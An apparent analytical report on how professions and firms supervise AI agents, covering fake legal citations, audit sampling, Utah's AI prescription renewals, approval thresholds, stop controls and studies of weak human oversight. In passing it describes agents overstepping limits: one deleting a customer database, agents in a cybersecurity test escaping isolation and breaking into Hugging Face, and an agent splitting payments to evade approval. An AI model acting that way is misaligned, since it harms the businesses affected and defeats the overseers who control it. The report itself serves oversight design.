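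AI can miss its own errors, as a lawyer in New York found. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher*, a trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. The defendant's lawyer said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. He repeated the mistake in later filings, even after the judge had demanded an explanation. She entered judgment against his client in February 2026 and in October ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

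The lawyers in *Malkeet Lnu v. Blanche* made matters worse by denying that they had used AI and calling their false citations typographical errors. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for the western states warned lawyers to read everything they cite, and said it was punishing breaches of duties that apply whether or not a lawyer uses AI.

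### Forty citations

Even a very accurate agent produces a bad brief fairly often, because a brief contains many citations. If each of *n* citations is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each citation has a 0.5% chance of being false, a brief with 40 citations has about an 18% chance of containing at least one false citation (1 − 0.995^40). A lawyer who files 50 such briefs a year would put false material before a court in about nine of them. At an error rate of 0.05%, the lawyer would still file about one such brief a year. A check that catches 95% of errors would reduce the original 18% to about 1%.

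Suppose the check takes three minutes a citation, or two hours for the brief, and the lawyer's time costs $600 an hour. She spends $1,200 to find an average of 0.2 false citations, or $6,000 for each one found. That looks cheap next to the outcome of *Flycatcher*. At an error rate of 0.05%, each false citation would cost $60,000 to find, and a firm that considered only the money might stop checking, though professional duty would still require it.

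Real errors may not be independent. An agent may do well on familiar subjects and badly where few decisions exist, so false citations may cluster in the same brief, as they did in *Flycatcher* and Al-Haroun's case. If each brief has 40 citations, an average error rate of 0.5% could mean that one brief in 50 contains ten false citations and the rest contain none. Checking five random citations in a bad brief would then find at least one false citation 78% of the time. If a brief has only one false citation, the same check finds it 12.5% of the time. A lawyer seldom knows whether the errors are clustered or isolated, which is a good reason to check every citation.

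### What the other professions check and record

Other professions require different kinds of checking. The table lists the usual requirements, which vary by country and, in the United States, by state.

| Work | Who vouches for it | What that person must check | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court filing | The lawyer who signs | That authorities exist and support the argument | The signed filing |
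| Prescription | The clinician who prescribes | The patient's condition, history and other medicines | The prescription and an entry in the patient's notes |
| Company audit | The partner in charge | That the evidence is sufficient and reliable enough for the opinion | Working papers showing who did and reviewed the work, and when |
| Engineering design | The licensed engineer who seals it | The design decisions and calculations, as the work proceeds | Sealed and dated drawings |

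Auditors come closest to accepting that nobody can check everything. An auditor tests samples to give "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to an investor. If 5% of a company's invoices were wrong, a random sample of 59 would include at least one bad invoice about 95% of the time, so finding none is decent evidence that fewer than 5% are wrong.

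An agent could examine all 100,000 invoices instead of 59. That removes sampling uncertainty, but the agent might clear a whole category of false invoices. The auditor therefore has to test the agent's judgement, perhaps by drawing her sample from the invoices it cleared. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditing American listed companies, has updated its rules on software that analyses whole sets of records. The auditor still has to decide whether the results are sufficient evidence, and the partner in charge remains responsible for supervising the work.

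Records matter more in auditing than in law. American auditors must keep working papers for seven years, and an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to follow them. A person reviewing an AI agent's work has to record her own conclusions, because the agent's log can show every invoice it opened but not that a person considered whether the audit test made sense.

### Responsible charge in engineering

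American engineers have a stricter rule about when supervision must happen. An engineer may seal a design only if she was in "responsible charge" of it, which the model law for state licensing boards defines as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that the engineer has to take part while the design develops, and that reviewing drawings after someone else has finished them isn't enough.

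If an agent designed a footbridge overnight, the engineer would therefore have a problem under this rule even if every calculation were correct and she checked them all in the morning. She would need to have set the loads, chosen the type of structure and had the chance to reject the main decisions along the way. The rule requires both advance and live supervision, whereas a lawyer can satisfy the duty in *Ayinde* by checking a finished draft.

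In 1981, two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one with separate rods, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineers approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating the effect. Jack Gillum, the engineer whose seal was on the design, argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. Missouri revoked his licence, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988, ruling that he could not delegate the responsibility that came with the seal.

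The case supports the third step of the argument as strongly as any case about AI. It also shows why the timing rule exists, since a finished drawing shows which connection someone chose but rarely why they chose it or what they rejected.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

A licensed clinician is ordinarily responsible for each prescription, including routine renewals. Utah has relaxed that rule for one company, Doctronic, whose AI system asks patients about their health and decides whether to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state-approved American programme in which an AI system legally takes part in such decisions. The programme covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, depression and high blood pressure, according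 to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients in the 12-month pilot before the system sends it to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, licensed clinicians review every decision afterwards. In the first phase, Doctronic must report monthly counts of requests, acceptances and refusals to the state, along with the physicians' decisions. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from AI and can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician.

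Accounts differ on whether the first threshold is 250 patients across all drugs or, as Medical Economics (2026) reports, 250 decisions in each class of drug. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. A system could pass this easier test without anyone having seen how it handled a rarely prescribed drug. Medical Economics adds that the system defers to a clinician when it is uncertain or detects something unusual, but this helps only with mistakes in decisions that it flags as doubtful.

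Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when the pilot was still in its first phase. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 100 requests, physicians therefore objected to six or seven renewals that the system would have approved. Some may have objected out of caution, and the sample was small. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, so the state's AI office began an independent review. Even so, a 9% disagreement rate is too high to justify dropping advance approval without knowing what the disagreements were about.

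Fortune (2026) described the system as prescribing with "no doctor required" and reported objections from physicians' groups. The description was premature while physicians approved every renewal, but the pilot is heading that way. Once physicians review prescriptions only afterwards, none of them vouches for a prescription before the pharmacy receives it. The pharmacist who dispenses it is a licensed professional, but may know far less about the patient than the prescriber would.

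The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also considers whether to require that the system have access to patients' existing health records, and compares the system with the way clinicians ordinarily renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, since a busy doctor may also approve a renewal without reading much of the patient's file. But if ordinary renewals get too little scrutiny, the pilot could repeat that weakness for many more patients.

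Utah shows that the third step of the argument depends on rules a government can change. The state made a temporary, conditional exception for the later renewals. It didn't find that a physician had adequately checked them by relying on software.

### Garfield.Law

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales set up to provide legal services mainly through AI, but kept a named human accountable. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its system drafts reminder letters and court documents, and guides clients through the small claims process.

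The regulator required that the client approve each step and that the firm carry the insurance every solicitors' firm needs. Named solicitors remain accountable for whatever the system produces. The firm also stopped the system from proposing case law, the type of output that caused the trouble in *Ayinde*, instead of paying someone to check it.

Garfield's prices cover little time for a solicitor to review each document. At launch, the firm charged £2 for a reminder letter and £7.50 for a formal letter before legal action. If a solicitor's time costs £120 an hour, £2 pays for one minute and £7.50 for less than four. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, said at the launch that he would check every document at first and only samples later.

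Sampling is probably adequate for reminder letters, which are similar to one another and do limited harm if wrong. It is less suitable for a disputed claim with unusual facts. By the auditor's arithmetic above, finding no mistakes in a sample of 59 letters would show only that the error rate was probably below 5%, and a firm sending thousands of letters would want a larger sample. Client approval is a weak substitute, because a café owner who needs the firm's help probably wouldn't spot a legal mistake.

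Garfield keeps the professional duty but meets it mostly by controlling the system. A solicitor there vouches for the firm's process for producing letters after testing it, restricting it and sampling the results. California's new statute may allow something similar. On Mondaq's reading, it permits firms built around automation if attorneys make real decisions at important points and don't merely approve what the software proposes.

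### When failing to follow AI becomes negligent

Professionals already vouch for a lot of work they haven't checked. A doctor who prescribes based on a blood test doesn't repeat the lab analysis, and a structural engineer doesn't solve her modelling software's equations by hand. Partners sign letters that trainees wrote. If these people are acting responsibly, the second step of the argument can't mean that a professional must inspect each piece of work herself. An agent with a better record than the trainee seems to deserve at least as much trust.

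Laboratories do check blood tests, by regularly running samples whose true values they know, so they can detect a faulty machine. A blood test also measures one thing, whereas an agent drafting legal advice may meet a new kind of problem every day, and nobody has a set of correct answers to compare its work with. The barrister in *Ayinde* was a trainee, and that case suggests trainees' work should be checked too. But these arguments for checking are weaker where an agent does a narrow task many thousands of times and someone measures its errors, as could become the case with prescription renewals and debt letters.

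The law may then go further and penalise professionals who refuse to use AI. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that common practice is not a complete defence, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. A lawyer who misses a decisive precedent that any AI system would have found could face a similar argument.

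Courts have usually protected doctors more than tug owners by judging them against what competent doctors customarily do. This standard delays a legal duty to use better technology but doesn't prevent it, because doctors change their customs as the evidence changes. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, argued that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use diagnostic systems that outperform them. A doctor who overruled such a system and was wrong would have trouble defending herself. Hospitals would see little reason to pay for a second opinion that was usually worse, so doctors would gradually stop making these diagnoses.

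Human review can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI system misreads 20 scans in 1,000. A doctor reviews them all and overrules it 40 times, correcting ten errors but adding 30 new ones, so patients receive 40 wrong readings instead of 20. People and AI can also do better together, as radiologists did in a large Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography. But if a hospital found that its own figures looked like those in this example, requiring the doctor to approve every scan would be hard to defend as diligence.

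A court that accepted such evidence would change what counts as adequate checking. The doctor might satisfy her duty by confirming that the scan belongs to the right patient, that the system has been tested on people like him, and that nothing in his history makes the result implausible. She might need a strong reason to reject the system's reading. Standards for engineers and auditors could change in the same way for calculations and record checks on which AI performance has been measured well.

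Even after this shift in the standard, a doctor would still have to vouch for the work. She would have to choose the system, know the limits of the evidence for it and notice when a patient falls outside them, and a licensing board could still discipline her for doing this badly. *The T.J. Hooper* supports at least this point, since the owner's duty to fit a radio did not relieve the tug's master of deciding whether to sail. A better diagnostic system also would not excuse a lawyer from looking up 40 citations, because the standard changes separately for each kind of work as evidence about that work accumulates.

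Froomkin and his colleagues worried that if doctors stop making independent diagnoses, there may be little new material for correcting a system's mistakes or teaching it about a new disease, because systems learn from cases that doctors have labelled. They proposed changing the legal standard of care to require meaningful participation by physicians. Where a doctor's involvement makes results worse, under this proposal, today's patients would accept some harm so that medicine can still find errors later. A hospital could reduce this conflict by having doctors read a random sample of scans without seeing the system's answer, and using their readings to test the system without automatically changing the patient's diagnosis.

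## How organisations set and enforce supervision

Most AI agents at work do tasks that need no licence, and most are not covered by laws that require human oversight. Many firms supervise them anyway because the firms' own money, data and customers are at risk.

Supervision lets a firm cap its losses. An unsupervised agent can save a firm money on average and still ruin it with one mistake. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills and, on average, sends $2 million to the wrong account once every 20 years. The average loss is $100,000 a year, which may be less than the agent saves in wages. But a company with $1 million in the bank wouldn't survive the mistake. Limiting the size of the payments the agent can make alone removes that risk at almost no cost.

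Firms also depend on separation of duties, an old bookkeeping rule that nobody can both set up a supplier and pay it, so a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. If one agent does both jobs, a fraudster has to fool only that agent. Splitting the jobs between two copies of the same model protects less than it appears to, because a message that fools one copy may well fool the other. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, warns that one weakness in a shared model can spread through all of a firm's agents at once.

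Customers may insist on controls too. Large companies send their suppliers questionnaires with hundreds of questions about data protection and access. One financial institution in Hong Kong used to spend more than 100 hours on such a questionnaire, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. A supplier that can't say what its agents have access to may lose the contract. Businesses have less reason to add controls when their customers don't care about them, as is probably the case for a café that uses an agent to order milk.

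Finally, a named person has to be able to act when something goes wrong. If a supplier rings to say that its money has gone to a stranger's account, the company may have only hours to get the bank to recall the payment. Without a named person, finance and IT may each assume the other is dealing with the agent.

### The parts of a policy

A supervision policy should start by naming the agent's owner. The World Economic Forum wants named people for five decisions: setting the agent's role, granting it authority, accepting the risk, supervising its consequential acts and approving changes to it. In a small firm, two people might cover all five. IMDA lets a firm tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or another agent that supervises it. Naming a person is better, because someone specific has to be reachable at night and a supervising agent can't be held accountable. Since the owner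 will be blamed if the agent does harm, they also need the power to change its permissions and switch it off.

The owner then writes down what the agent is for, what it must leave alone, which systems and data it uses, and when it must hand over to a person. In the playbook, this record is called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, and each use of an agent needs its own. If the research manager's correspondence agent began screening job applicants, she would need a second profile, even though the software was the same.

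Both the playbook and the Singapore framework recommend least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. IMDA adds that employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have, and that firms should enforce limits in the surrounding software where they can. Blocking a tool in software is a stronger safeguard than instructing the agent not to use it. At PocketOS, the agent had standing instructions against destructive actions, but its token let it delete the customer database.

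Under the playbook, when one agent calls another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. Suppose a bookkeeping agent may read invoices and make payments, and a reporting agent may read invoices and email the board. When the bookkeeping agent calls the reporting agent, the reporting agent may read invoices but may not email the board. Without this rule, an agent could get around its limits by asking another agent to do what it may not do itself.

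Organisations then set approval thresholds based on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. Dayos, a company that automates office software, contributed its scheme for IT requests to the Singapore framework. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
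| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves them without an engineer; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Releases of live software, security changes | Nothing |

The scheme is sensible, but Dayos goes too far in calling everything in the first row fully reversible. An impostor who gets an employee's password reset can read her files before anyone notices, and a second reset can't undo that. Dayos has the person who made the request confirm the agent's solution, which doesn't help if that person is the impostor.

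For payments, a firm can estimate where the threshold should be. Let *r* be the cost of a review, *p* the chance that the agent has made a mistake, *c* the share of mistakes a reviewer catches, and *u* the share of a wrong payment that the firm never gets back. Reviewing a payment of *x* dollars saves *p × c × u × x* on average, so the review pays for itself when *x* is above

x* = r / (p × c × u)

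Suppose a review costs $10, the agent gets one payment in 200 wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, and half the money in any wrong payment the reviewer misses is lost for good. Review is then worth its cost for payments above $5,000. If only 5% of the money were lost, that threshold would rise to $50,000. This calculation uses only average losses, so the firm still needs a hard limit to block the rare payment that would ruin it.

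Logs let someone reconstruct what happened. For consequential actions, the World Economic Forum wants a record of the information and tools the agent used, who approved the action and what followed. The systems that carry out the agent's commands should write this record, because an agent that misreports its work will also misreport it in its own log.

A stop control lets the owner pause the agent, withdraw its access and shut it down without leaving work half done. OpenAI has built an unusually thorough one, called Control Room, for its research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an identity number, which the system checks each time the job requests output from a model. Once someone orders a stop, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no job can get output. IMDA recommends the same default for approvals, with an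 agent doing nothing when it can't reach its supervisor.

A stop control can prevent later bad actions but rarely the first. Control Room would not have saved PocketOS's database, which the agent deleted in nine seconds. Control Room's 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring program has detected the problem and triggered the stop. OpenAI has published no figures on how often it uses the system or how many of the alarms were false, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

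After an incident or a near miss, the owner finds the cause and changes the policy. The playbook treats any change to an agent's scope, tools or authority as a new decision that needs new evidence and signatures. It requires similar care when retiring an agent, because an unused account can still make payments until someone closes it.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a wholesaler receives 60 invoices a day from its suppliers. Fifty are for less than $5,000 and come to about $40,000 in total. The company gives an agent the job of checking and paying them, and makes the accounts-payable manager its owner. Using the $5,000 threshold from the formula, the rules might be:

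| Action | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Read invoices and match them to orders and delivery records | Runs freely |
| Ask a supplier for a missing order number | Runs freely |
| Pay a matched invoice of up to $5,000 to an established supplier | Runs freely, up to $60,000 a day in total |
| Pay more than $5,000, or pay an invoice that doesn't match | One person approves |
| Make the first payment to a new supplier or a changed bank account | One person approves |
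| Pay more than $50,000 | Two people approve |
| Add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details | Barred |
| Change its own limits or edit the log | Barred |

If each review takes six minutes, an employee who reviews only the ten large invoices a day spends about an hour on them. Reviewing all 60 would take six hours, and the company would gain little from using the agent.

A fraudster posing as an established supplier might email to say that its bank account has changed. The agent can't update the account, however convincing the message is, so it passes the request to the clerk who maintains the supplier records. She rings the supplier on the number already on file. If she skips the call and enters the new account, a colleague still has to approve the first payment to it. The fraudster has to get past two people, as they would have before the company had an agent.

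The agent could also cause trouble without an attacker. If the company judges it by how fast it clears invoices, it might split a $9,800 bill into two payments of $4,900 to avoid waiting for approval. The payment system therefore has to add up everything paid against each order. It also has to enforce the daily limit, since an agent that has lost track of its instructions may have forgotten the limit too. If nobody notices the agent misbehaving all day, it can pay out at most $60,000 without approval, and only to accounts the company already knows. Setting the limit to zero at weekends prevents a problem that starts on Friday from tripling the loss by Monday.

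In the Singapore framework, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that makes data privacy technology, describes a stricter arrangement for its own payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director decides which records the agent may use and caps its total payout at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The agent never sees a salary or a bank account number, so a planted instruction can't make it reveal one. Tight limits suit payroll because the company knows almost exactly what it will pay, whereas a wholesaler's invoices vary from day to day.

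### Five published policies

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for Microsoft's own MAI models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) explains that the code ranks above the policies of the business that operates a model, which rank above the user's instructions. Models must accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and stay within their authorised scope. A model should fail a task rather than break a rule to finish it, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

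That last rule addresses the fault OpenAI had to weigh in GPT-6.1 Astra, which persisted when it should have stopped to ask. But Microsoft had not trained any model on the draft at the time of publication. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft planned a revised version for late 2026, to guide development from 2027. Training a model on even the final code wouldn't guarantee that it behaved accordingly, so an employer using the model would still need to limit what it could access.

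The July 2025 version of Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* is part of the contract terms for business customers who build applications on its AI services. It requires these customers to put strong technical controls on what their applications decide and do, including applications that act autonomously. A customer that lets an agent run without such controls could therefore be in breach of contract even where no law applies.

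OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mostly describes rules that the company already applies to itself. Its models pass through research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal use with access to tools. It tightened these rules after an incident in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone couldn't contain highly capable models, and now uses several layers of protection in case one fails.

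These are the strongest commitments in the group, but OpenAI judges its own compliance. Internal safety advisers may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. An ordinary employer has less dangerous work to supervise and far fewer engineers, but it can still require a review before an agent gets wider access.

The other two documents are advice. The World Economic Forum wrote its playbook with Capgemini, a consulting firm that helps companies adopt AI and so stands to gain if they follow the playbook. The playbook draws on workshops and interviews, and offers no evidence that firms using its profiles lose less money than others. Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according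 to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework's case studies are useful as designs, but the companies were describing their own products and systems.

| Document | Status | Who must follow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's Humanist AI Code of Conduct | Draft | Nobody yet |
| Microsoft's terms for AI services | Contract | Customers who build on those services |
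| OpenAI's frontier risk rules | Company policy in force | OpenAI's own staff |
| World Economic Forum playbook | Advice | Nobody |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary government guidance | Nobody |

The two sets of advice differ on when a person must approve an action. IMDA suggests human approval for irreversible actions, such as making payments and sending messages. Applied literally, that would require someone to approve all 60 of the wholesaler's invoices and every reply from the correspondence agent. But elsewhere its framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The World Economic Forum's playbook accepts that fixed rules in software can replace human checkpoints when an agent takes a great many actions. The playbook's approach is better for small payments, because a program can compare an invoice with an order more consistently than a tired clerk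 can, but a program is much less useful for deciding whether a message will offend a funder.

### How many firms have such policies

The available surveys suggest that many firms adopted agents before they had rules for them. SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, commissioned a survey of technology professionals in 2025. It found that 82% of their organisations used AI agents but only 44% had policies for securing them, and 80% said their agents had done something unintended. Deloitte, which sells advice on AI, surveyed more than 3,000 business and technology leaders later that year. Only about one in five said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

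In a 2025 study of 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches, about 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. The Ponemon Institute ran the study, and IBM, which sells AI governance software, sponsored it. The figure covers all AI, not only agents, and organisations that have suffered a breach may have weaker controls than most.

Each sponsor profits when companies worry about governance, so the exact percentages warrant caution. The surveys also date from 2025, and firms may have improved since. But respondents were describing their own employers, and some will have counted a policy that nobody enforces. None of the surveys checked whether an agent's actual permissions matched the written ones, and PocketOS shows how much the two can differ. Plans to use agents are more common than rules for them. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), an earlier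 report in the same series, reported that 82% of executives planned to adopt agents within three years.

### When approvals slow the work

Some managers complain that approval rules waste the speed they bought the agent for. If an agent can finish a job in ten minutes but stops four times for approval, and each request waits 15 minutes for an answer, the job takes 70 minutes. The employee who answers may soon click "approve" without reading, because people tire and come to trust a system that is usually right. The approvals then delay the work without providing any supervision. The World Economic Forum also warns that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals.

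Organisations usually respond by requiring approval only for actions that are consequential or irreversible. The wholesaler does this by leaving five invoices in six to the agent. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, works in a similar way. It can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for the rest of the session. Users can permanently approve a type of command within a project, although a later command that looks suspicious needs new approval. Standing approvals prevent many interruptions, but a permission given for a harmless purpose may later cover a harmful one.

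Approval thresholds work well when the stakes are known in advance, as with the size of a payment. They work less well when harm builds up from small actions, such as the correspondence agent's refusals to students. No single refusal would reach the threshold, so someone has to check the totals afterwards.

An approval requirement fails if the agent decides which actions are serious. PocketOS's agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only test data, so a rule telling it to seek approval for consequential actions might not have prevented the deletion. The system that carries out the actions should classify them, for instance by treating every deletion of stored data as irreversible, whatever the agent believes.

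Firms can often avoid choosing between slow approvals and the risk of harm by making actions reversible. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, which protects customers without requiring anyone's approval. The wholesaler could hold its payments until the end of the day while a program looks for duplicates and unusual amounts. If that let it cancel most wrong payments in time, it could use the formula to justify a threshold well above $5,000, and its staff would have fewer payments to approve. A hold is less useful when the agent needs to act at once, such as to block a stolen card. In that case, the bank may do better to let the agent act and give the customer a quick way to unblock the card.

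## Whether people can supervise agents well enough

Every argument for supervision depends on the supervisor catching enough mistakes to matter. The wholesaler's $10 review was worthwhile for payments above $5,000, assuming the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes. If she catches only 13.6%, the threshold rises to about $29,400, and reviewing a $10,000 payment costs about three times what it saves.

The lower figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent, which asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had answered 50 or more requests.

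The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad approval had no consequences for them, and a developer protecting her own company's database would probably do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was moving customers to an automated check that lets the agent run for longer. But low stakes don't easily explain why refusals fell so far within a session, since the stakes didn't change during it.

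In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone is little evidence of how carefully they check, because most requests are harmless. Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans it shows them for approval. Some of these rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people do read the plans.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, however, that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of one command. At PocketOS, a plan to fix a login problem in the test environment would have looked sensible.

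### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Even a motivated person can't keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, so operators of more reliable automation get less practice and are less prepared when it fails.

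Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. If the research manager sees the agent's proposal to decline a meeting before she has thought about the request, she is likely to start from "decline" and look for reasons to agree with it. Another cause is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

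Loss of skill takes longer to appear and is harder to measure. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, but this falls far short of showing that they supervise badly. More direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before its introduction. The study was observational, so something else may have changed too, but the fall is large.

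Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train the next version on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next user even less careful. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't measure how much it affects any real agent.

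Errors also get harder to spot as they get rarer. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Suppose the manager reads 1,000 of her agent's replies and misses mistakes at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. If 10% of the replies are bad, she catches 84 and misses 16, while if only 1% are bad, she catches seven and misses three. She catches a smaller share of the mistakes when the agent is better, but her correspondents still receive far fewer bad replies. Better agents can therefore improve results overall despite Bainbridge's irony, though the manager catches far fewer mistakes per hour of reading and is least alert to the rare ones, which may do the most harm.

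### How experienced users supervise

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned which search results to trust. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives the user a document to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions partway through a plan of many steps. This makes agents harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

As users of Anthropic's coding agent gain experience, they seem to shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's report on its own users, found that new users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the share at over 40% among users with 750 or more sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, in about 9% of turns,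 up from 5%.

This could be better supervision, since it saves attention for the moments that need it. But part of the change would happen anyway, because a user who approves each action can stop the agent by saying no, while one who has turned approvals off has to interrupt it. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which give them more to interrupt. The data cover only interruptions, so they can't show how many mistakes nobody interrupted.

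Interviews give a less reassuring picture of how people watch. The 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely monitored agents as they worked, and most never set out to read an agent's reasoning. They mainly reviewed the finished code, using four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had done what its plan said.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
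- They skimmed the output and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before. They read every line, and every line looked fine to them. Another developer, working on part of a larger system, also read every line but could explain each one in meetings. A manager who asks only whether someone reviewed the code will hear "yes" from both, even though the first kind of reading catches far fewer problems.

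Each shortcut saves time and usually works. But a developer who relies on all of them can still miss an agent that departs from its plan, writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and summarises the work confidently. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents have improved since then, but they also take on longer tasks, which are harder to check at a glance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on more recent interviews, found that software practitioners vary their attention with the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they have. Several skip the agent's reasoning because there is too much of it.

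### Checking finished work

People do better when checking is their only task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser to answer questions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

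The final study compared the agent's ordinary log with a new display that listed the task's requirements, the assumptions the agent had made and the evidence for each. Participants judged eight finished answers, four with each display, and had about five minutes per answer. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary log and 77% with the new display.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the old display. The new display helped people find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. A row of green ticks may have reassured them about requirements that the agent had only claimed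 to meet.

The participants' catch rate of 54% was far better than the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, although the tasks and the people were too different for a strict comparison. The participants knew their job was to judge each answer, and they spent nearly four minutes on it. Anthropic's testers were trying to do other work when a request interrupted them. If the difference reflects how the two groups were working, an organisation should ask for fewer reviews and give people enough time for each.

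Supervisors need more than time to make checking an AI's work bearable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system tended to make mistakes and check there, or to focus on borderline marks.

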